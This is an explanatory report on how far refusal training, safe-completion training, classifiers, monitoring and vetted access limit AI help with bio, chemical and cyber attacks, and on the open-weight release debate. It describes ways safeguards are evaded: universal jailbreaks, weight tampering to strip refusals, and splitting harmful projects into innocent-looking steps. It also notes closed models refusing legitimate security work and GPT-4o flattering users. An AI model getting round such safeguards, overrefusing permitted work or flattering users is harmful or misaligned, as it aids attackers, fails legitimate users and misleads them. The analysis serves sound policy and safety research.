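# How far safety training limits AI help with dangerous technical tasks, and the risk from open-weight models

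## What safety training, uplift and open weights mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Much of what makes them useful to a virologist or a network engineer would also help someone trying to spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore use safety training to teach their models to withhold help that could do serious harm, and many run further checks around the model while people use it.

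How much these measures achieve depends on who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that contain what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, change them and run them on their own or rented computers. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Chinese companies such as Moonshot have all released open-weight models.

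Developers worry most about models helping people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Uplift, the usual measure of a model's contribution to such a task, is the increase in a person's chance of success when they have the model.

### Protection trained into the weights

Refusal training is the older method. The developer trains the model to sort requests into those it should answer fully and those it should refuse. This works well for plainly malicious requests but badly for dual-use ones, which could come from a student, a professional or an attacker, because the decision depends on how the request looks. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a case in which o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, fully answered one version of a question and refused another that asked for the same facts.

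Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is safe-completion training. It judges the answer as well as the request. In the first stage the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers something safer instead. In the second stage the model produces answers and two automatic graders score each one between 0 and 1, for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h). The reward is the product:

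r = h × s

Suppose, with invented scores, that a detailed answer gets 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety because it seriously breaks the rules, so its total is 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal is safe but nearly useless and might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation with a pointer to legitimate resources might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards answers of that sort. The policy behind the safety score also changed, from whether a person was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to it. The model should still refuse when a user clearly states harmful intent, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

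OpenAI's researchers tested safe-completion training by comparing it with refusal training on two models that had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training. An automatic grader scored four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Among answers graded safe, its answers were a little more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point more helpful, on a scale of 1 to 4, on malicious ones. Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one.

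Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Share of comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The share of answers with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models scored equally on safety under the automatic grader, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. So safety improved modestly and helpfulness improved more, but reviewers still rated about one answer in ten unsafe.

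Yuan and colleagues also report a much bigger difference between two commercial models. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to the biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the gap cannot be attributed to safety training alone. Both models in the controlled pair had some safety training, so that experiment compares two methods and does not show how much either one reduces an attacker's chances compared with no safety training.

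OpenAI's public summary of the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, presents the method as a way to make models more useful without giving up safety, which fairly describes the evidence.

### Protection that needs a host

The remaining layers work only while someone runs them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the company's layers as trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection and disruption of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable widely available model, gives the fullest public account of such a set of layers.

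A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that labels text or activity as harmful or harmless. In the simplest setup, one classifier checks the request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and answer together before the person sees the answer. For Astra, OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model works out which category of threat, if any, the answer falls into, and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk settings, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a second check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

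Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead has an older, less capable model answer flagged requests. The company explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happens when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic's early figures put this at fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company concedes that the classifiers catch some harmless work.

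An attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent and spread them over days or accounts, so monitoring covers more than single exchanges. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its strongest models partly to find such attacks. When an account passes a risk threshold at OpenAI, it gets a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. The company may then tighten the blocking, restrict access to biological or cyber capabilities, or ban the account. For biology, OpenAI reasons that a novice would need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so a single harmful answer matters less than whether the person can keep getting such answers. That argument is weaker for any harm that needs only a few answers.

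The last layer is vetted access, which gives approved people a more permissive version. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their system card as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI does something similar through a tier called Daybreak Blue. With ordinary access, Astra completes 2.4% of the tasks in a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate that a software flaw can be used. With Daybreak Blue, it completes 92%. The model has the ability in both cases, and the host controls who can use it.

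### What goes when the weights are published

A downloaded model's only built-in safeguard is its training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can ship filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. The developer also can't check who is using the model, watch what they do or ban them.

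| Layer | Where it sits | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and safe-completion training | In the weights | Travels with each copy, until someone alters that copy |
| Stricter refusals for suspect accounts | Trained into the weights, switched on by the host | Whoever runs the copy controls the switch |
| Classifiers on requests, answers and internal activity | Separate software | Absent unless the person running the copy adds them |
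| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | The host's records and staff | Absent |
| Vetted access to a stronger version | The host's accounts | Every downloader holds the same weights |
| Repairs and withdrawal | The host's servers | Cannot reach copies already made |

The second row describes a feature of Astra that depends on both the weights and the host. OpenAI trained the model to adopt a more cautious boundary on demand, so the caution is in the weights. The host decides when to use it, and OpenAI turns it on for accounts it considers risky.

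Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which probably matters a good deal. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

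A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still add filters and ban abusers, but these measures don't affect people who run their own copies.

The term "unprotected models" covers three kinds of model, and a developer has different means of influencing each.

- **An open-weight model released with weak safeguards.** Its developer did little safety training, or did it badly, and the model answers dangerous requests as it comes. A more careful developer could have prevented this before release.
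- **An open-weight model that someone has tampered with.** Its developer may have trained it carefully, but a later user changed the weights so that it no longer refuses. What counts here is tamper resistance, meaning how much effort, data and computing the change takes. Such versions are easy to come by: CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a search term for models altered to stop refusing. Many of those may be variants of the same few originals.
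- **A model that somebody trains independently without safeguards.** No other developer's care in releasing weights affects it directly. The obstacles are money, computing power, data and skill. A closed model can still contribute if the builder trains on its answers, a practice known as distillation, and Anthropic gives this as one reason why Fable 5's classifiers also look for large-scale attempts to copy its abilities.

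Closed-model developers also make a fourth kind of model, the helpful-only model, which has no refusal training. Only the company and trusted testers use it, to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

### Measuring the help a model gives

Uplift compares two success rates for the same person and the same task:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

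Uplift is zero if a library and a search engine would have served the person equally well, however alarming the model's answers look. Anthropic also uses "uplift" to mean help towards serious harm that people could not have got from other sources.

Researchers sometimes report uplift as a ratio, dividing the chance of success with the model by the chance without it. A rise from 10% to 30% is a ratio of 3 and a difference of 20 percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also a ratio of 3, but a difference of only 0.2 points. The ratio helps compare people who start from different levels, while the difference determines how many additional attempts succeed. A skilled attacker who would succeed 60% of the time unaided can gain at most 40 points from any model, a ratio of about 1.7.

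Residual uplift is what remains once safeguards are in place. It belongs to a particular person making a particular effort. An example with invented numbers shows how it relates to the rest. Suppose that a person attempting some dangerous task would have these chances of success:

| Best help available (invented figures) | Chance of success | Difference from internet alone | Ratio to internet alone |
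|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 10% | – | 1.0 |
| Frontier model with safeguards | 14% | 4 points | 1.4 |
| Open-weight model without effective safeguards | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| Frontier model without safeguards | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Before the open-weight model is published, the frontier model would give 20 points of uplift without safeguards and gives 4 with them, so the safeguards remove 16 of the 20 points. After it is published, a person who can run the open-weight model can reach 25% instead of 14%. The frontier model's safeguards have not changed or failed, but for that person they now only prevent the rise from 25% to 30%, which is 5 of the 20 points.

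The calculation assumes that combining the two models would not raise the chance above 25%. It also applies only to people who have the hardware and skill to run the open model, or access to a host that runs it without filters. For everyone else, the frontier safeguards still lower the chance by 16 points. If half of the people who might make the attempt could use the open model, the average reduction would be 10.5 points.

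The 14% in the example is not a fixed property of the model either, since a more determined person may get more out of it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build this into a formula. The group includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They define the risk in a given situation as

risk = a × D × (average chance of success)

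where *a* is the number of attempts expected in a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, and the average runs over the different amounts of time that people are willing to spend. Their uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model deployed minus the risk with no such model deployed, which makes it a residual uplift in expected damage.

In the formula, safeguards add a delay. A person who wants answers to *r* dangerous requests and can use *Q* of them a day needs r/Q days with an unprotected model. With the protected model, the same person also spends E(r) days getting past the safeguards, so reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days. For example (with invented figures again), 40 requests at two a day take 20 days with the unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the person reaches the same chance of success on day 50, or not at all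 if they give up sooner.

In practice a company would estimate E(r) by paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards and timing them. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume, for instance, that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that novices would put the same requests to a protected model, in the same order, as to an unprotected one. Even so, the formula shows why a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse) can matter so much if it works on almost any request and becomes public. E(r) then falls sharply for everyone who has the jailbreak, and the 14% in the example rises back towards 30%. In one illustrative simulation they ran, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A host can use that time to repair the safeguards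 or shut off access. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable remedy, and once one person has tampered with the model, others can download the result.

Marginal risk is the danger that publishing a model adds to what existing models, search engines and books already allow. In the example, the open-weight model adds 15 percentage points for a person who previously had only the internet and 11 for a person who already had the protected frontier model. If another open model offering 24% had already been available, the new one would have added only 1 point.

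The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on the order in which models appear. Eleven successive open releases, each one point better than the last, would take a person from 14% to 25%. A single release that made the same jump would have a marginal risk of 11 points. Someone judging each release against the one before could approve all eleven and reject the single jump, although both end at 25%.

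## The view that safeguards work and unprotected open models undo them

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, all worry that publishing a capable model's weights creates a danger that nobody can later undo. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his version on 27 July 2026 in a statement that Anthropic published after dozens of technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights. Put together, the three positions make an argument in four steps:

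1. A developer that keeps the weights can detect misuse, repair weak safeguards, decide who gets access and withdraw the model.
2. A developer that publishes the weights gives all of this up for good.
3. Attackers use whichever available model helps them most, so the most capable model with weak protection sets the risk.
4. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months. As long as the closed models' safeguards hold, defenders can use that time to prepare.

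If all four steps hold, safeguards on closed models do real good, but only until someone publishes a comparable model without them.

### What a developer gives up for good

A company that hosts its own model can detect misuse and respond to it. According to CBS News, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

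AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these losses as permanent, so releasing a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The permanence of an open release matters because developers keep learning about a model after they release it. Someone may find a new way to attack its safeguards, or build tools that get more out of it than the original tests did. AISI acknowledges that its tests probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because the testers didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. If a host learns that a model is more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the filters the same day. A developer can also publish a closed model later if it turns out to be harmless, but it can't take back a dangerous model once it has published it.

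This is a good reason for caution about models near a dangerous threshold, but it hardly applies to models far below one. Permanence also has benefits. AISI points out that a business building on an open-weight model can keep its data to itself and knows that no provider can change or retire the model. The danger from fixed weights may also shrink over time, at least in cybersecurity, because old copies of a model are less useful to an attacker once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. This applies less to biology, where people's vulnerability to a new virus doesn't go away so quickly.

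### The frontier of capability and the frontier of risk

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summarizes the third step: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." He was commenting on SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading closed models but refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

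The capability frontier is the most that any model can do. The risk frontier is the most that an attacker can get a model to do, given its safeguards. In the previous section's invented example, a person had a 14% chance of success with the protected frontier model and a 25% chance with the less capable open-weight model, so the open-weight model set the risk frontier for anyone able to run it.

If the closed developer improves its safeguards so that 14% becomes 11%, a person who can run the open-weight model still has a 25% chance. That chance also stays at 25% if the developer builds a much stronger model and protects it equally well. But if a new open-weight model reaches 28%, the risk rises by three percentage points, even though the new model is still less capable than the closed one.

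A single careless developer can therefore undo much of what careful ones achieve, so rules for closed models alone look inadequate. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but so far doesn't appear to cover open ones. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

The third step assumes that attackers look for the most helpful model. Some will use whichever model is easiest to use, and the safeguards on popular closed models still provide substantial protection against them.

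### Time to prepare

The capability lag gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models time to act before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. AISI calls this preparation time. On its cyber tests, the lag was recently four to seven months. In that time, defenders can use a closed model to look for flaws in their own software, fix them and get the fixes installed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to improve their basic security and to use AI in their defences.

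The value of the head start depends on how fast defenders move. If the lag is six months and a hospital takes eight months to find and install the fixes it needs, the hospital spends two months exposed to attackers who have an open-weight model of the same ability. Papadatos doubts that defenders can keep up because, he says, a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The lag could also change. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

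In biology, a lag of a few months would help much less. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, the case for restricting biological capabilities has to rest on the fact that a release can't be reversed, because no likely lag would be long enough to prepare.

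The head start also shrinks if the closed model's safeguards fail. An attacker who can jailbreak the closed model on launch day doesn't need to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Belfer Center at Harvard, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to work out what caused it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

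Stephen Casper explained the prediction about open weights in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects a very large AI-enabled attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The group counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds.

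The reasoning behind the prediction follows the choices that each group makes:

- **Developers** of closed models can leave hazardous biology out of the training data, train the model against tricky prompts, and monitor both conversations and users. Casper thinks that a developer who does all of this well can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer reliable options.
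- **Distributors** decide what they host. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face with the right keywords turns up 15,000 models that users have altered to stop refusing.
- **Governments**, in his view, can make catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure. He doesn't expect them to prevent every one, because he thinks any harmful capability that can exist will eventually spread widely.

The prediction is hard to prove wrong. Only an attack that used a well-protected closed model would refute it, and after such an attack people will be tempted to say the model's safeguards were poor. For a fair test, someone would have to grade the leading developers' safeguards beforehand. The prediction also covers both open-weight models and closed models from careless developers, so an attack that confirmed it might provide no evidence about open weights.

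Casper says that because open-weight models reliably stay about six months behind the leading closed models, one might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Testers can check this directly, but an open-weight model could reach that level without anyone using it for a major attack.

### Attackers jailbreak closed models too

The main objection is that closed models aren't safe either. According to the industry letter quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), attackers can breach or misuse closed models, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

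There is good evidence that safeguards can fail. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes plans for mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid.

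The usual reply is that a host can repair a jailbroken model, but nobody can recall published weights. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, the repair restores the delay that the jailbreak removed. This is true, but the host has to notice the jailbreak first.

Antonia Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer paper, has evidence that hosts often don't stop misuse. In an article republished by Homeland Security Newswire, she describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria. They told her that the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. Many of the requests would have looked harmless on their own. The interviews took place in 2025 and early 2026, so they provide little evidence about the newest safeguards, and Juelich notes that her cases fall short of mass-casualty attacks. Even so, hosts' power to ban users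 evidently didn't stop the group from building AI into its routine work over several years. The group did this with major commercial systems, so an attacker doesn't always need an unprotected model.

A host also has to look for the right kinds of misuse. The classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic describe concentrate on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so they may miss a plan for a bombing. That gap could explain some of the auditors' results, and a host could fix it once it knew about it.

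Other losses can't be undone. A host can't take back an answer that someone has already saved. And if someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer loses control of those copies, just as if it had published them.

Refusals alone don't clearly distinguish open models from closed ones. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five models failed, and open and closed models scored similarly. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The models whose guardrails someone had removed failed every time. The test recorded whether a model gave the researchers what they asked for, but it didn't establish that anyone could have acted on the answers.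 Results across so many models are also weak evidence about the few best-protected ones.

A closed model's advantage over an open-weight one comes mostly from what its host does after release. The advantage is large if the host monitors closely and fixes problems quickly, but very small if it does neither, which is why Casper's prediction includes careless closed developers.

### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic stands to gain

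The industry letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance. It also followed reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

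His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this threat, because the most dangerous model may be one that such a government trains in secret. His second fear is that people will misuse models for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones for such attacks, but he doesn't think banning American businesses from using them would help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

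He supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips.
- **Action against distillation.** Governments should deter companies from copying closed models' abilities on an industrial scale.
- **Mandatory safety tests.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable ones would be exempt. Amodei says that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

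Chip controls and action against distillation would probably also lengthen the capability lag, since many of the companies he accuses of distillation publish their weights. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that he favoured "rules of the road" that would allow open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is "at least as likely" and wants tests to settle the matter. His claim is more cautious than the four-step argument, which assumes that a capable open-weight model will raise the risk.

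Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors.

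Amodei denies any commercial motive. In his favor, he rejects a ban that he concedes would have protected American AI companies from competition, and the tests he wants would apply to Anthropic's own models. But action against distillation would directly protect what Anthropic sells, and large companies can absorb the cost of mandatory tests more easily than small ones. OpenAI, which also sells closed models but publishes some open-weight ones, eventually signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

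Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine closely where it would set the threshold for a "sufficiently capable" model, because the threshold determines which competitors have to pay for tests. It is a weaker reason to doubt the irreversibility argument, which AISI also makes and which doesn't depend on who benefits.

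## The view that open release adds little danger and strengthens defence

People who favour open release think that most of what an open-weight model offers an attacker is already available elsewhere, and that defenders gain at least as much from the model as attackers do. Nobody can take back published weights, but that matters only if publishing them made something worse, and supporters think critics have rarely shown that it did.

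### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave this view its most careful form. The group of 25 included academics as well as staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They argue that anyone who calls a release dangerous should assess its marginal risk. Their framework has six steps, which they applied to people using AI to search for software flaws automatically:

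1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had free tools that search for flaws. They need to find only one that works, while defenders have to deal with them all.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
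4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The group knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with one. A closed model's host can monitor use, but it can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Language models can also improve defensive testing tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
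6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumes that the balance between attack and defence won't change dramatically as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case, but their framework doesn't automatically favour openness. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, and saw no easy defence. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models require no skill, can be adapted to depict a particular person, and often run on a laptop or phone.

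The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. In biology, for instance, researchers had found that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that on its own it doesn't establish either that open models increase the risk or that the risk is low.

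They also admit that the framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the marginal risk with the benefits or count what society loses if the model stays closed. It doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, either.

### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the US government came to a similar view. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) adopted marginal risk as its measure and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, partly by measuring the capability lag, and be ready to restrict access if they grew. An NTIA fact sheet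 (2024) limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but official support for open weights has continued. On 24 November 2026 a White House official described "strong support" for them as long-standing policy, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. However, Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, pointed out that open-weight AI was missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

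Officials told AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the White House's voluntary pre-release tests would exclude open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) said the exclusion applies "at least for now". The administration is also weighing action against Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that it prefers banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them.

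The government has therefore kept closer to NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights than to its advice to monitor them. It could still test models after they come out, but that would be too late to block their release.

### What the July 2026 letter claims

Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry letter that Amodei answered. Its text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies, including Google, had signed it, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had.

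The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they don't think prohibition is the right response, and they ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups and researchers more computing power.

Their main security argument is that defenders need models comparable to attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, told CNN that businesses can use them to build cyber defences for their own needs. Closed models also sometimes refuse legitimate security work, and Hugging Face had to turn to open-weight models for this reason when it investigated a break-in. After the letter, Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders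 call open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

How much defenders gain from an open release depends on what they could already use. When Kapoor and colleagues made their low estimate in 2024, they assumed that defenders would have *better* tools than attackers, whereas the letter calls for *comparable* ones. A large software company with vetted access to the strongest closed model loses its advantage when an equally capable model becomes public. A small hospital without that access has no such advantage to lose, so the open model may be a clear improvement for it. The argument is strongest if closed developers leave many defenders without access.

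The argument also applies mainly to computer security. The letter doesn't mention biological weapons, and a hospital can't protect its patients from a new virus by running the same model as the attacker.

The signatories add that openness makes AI safer because many outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. This argument has some merit, since researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and closed developers often retire models, which prevents others from repeating experiments on them. But published weights reveal only part of how a developer made a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code.

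The letter compares open models to open-source software, where public scrutiny has helped people find and fix flaws. The comparison applies to faults that endanger a model's own users, such as a tendency to leak their data, because those users want the corrected version. Attackers, however, have no reason to replace their old copy with a safer one, so the comparison does not apply to misuse.

The letter's last security argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk because so many used chips from the same makers. Open weights should reduce this danger if people adapt them in different ways, but not by much if thousands of companies run the same popular model.

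The signatories offer no measurements for these claims, and many of them stand to profit. Open models spread demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of developers. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many backers want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks know a lot about network defence, but they also sell it. OpenAI also signed, although the New York Times reported that it, like Anthropic, was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls the whole discussion "extremely opportunistic" and suspects that everyone involved keeps it shallow on purpose.

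Some supporters of open release have less to gain from it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*. It sees the effect of restrictions on innovation and liberty as a greater risk at present than the models themselves.

### Balance and falsifiable forecasts

Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, which also signed the letter. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that open models are providing balance between attack and defence. He accepts that they help attackers. He thinks cyber incidents would clearly have increased if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become public in April 2026, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and defenders are putting more people and money into fixing flaws.

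He also thinks the leading critics of open weights have made a falsifiable prediction that current models will cause substantial harm of a new kind by crippling cyber infrastructure.

The challenge is fair, but some of the warnings he collected are easier to test than others. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", and no number of quiet months can refute that claim. A quiet period might also mean that defenders took the warnings seriously and fixed the worst flaws in time.

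Lambert's own forecast had the same problem. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine". After a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he conceded that he should have said what "fine" meant. He still largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous about it. For a proper test, both sides would have to agree beforehand on a period and a level of damage, such as the Belfer paper's threshold of a billion dollars. Even then, the result would apply only to cyber attacks and would not settle the question of biological ones.

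### Accepting deaths now to reduce a larger risk

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had this ability, but he still isn't sure that publishing them would be a mistake.

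Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts the toll of Covid-19 at 30 million and thinks that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 expected deaths a year

Pandemics of that size alone would account for 100,000 only if the increase were about 0.33 points. His total therefore depends on how far the true figure exceeds 0.1 and on the chance of something deadlier than Covid-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people would try.

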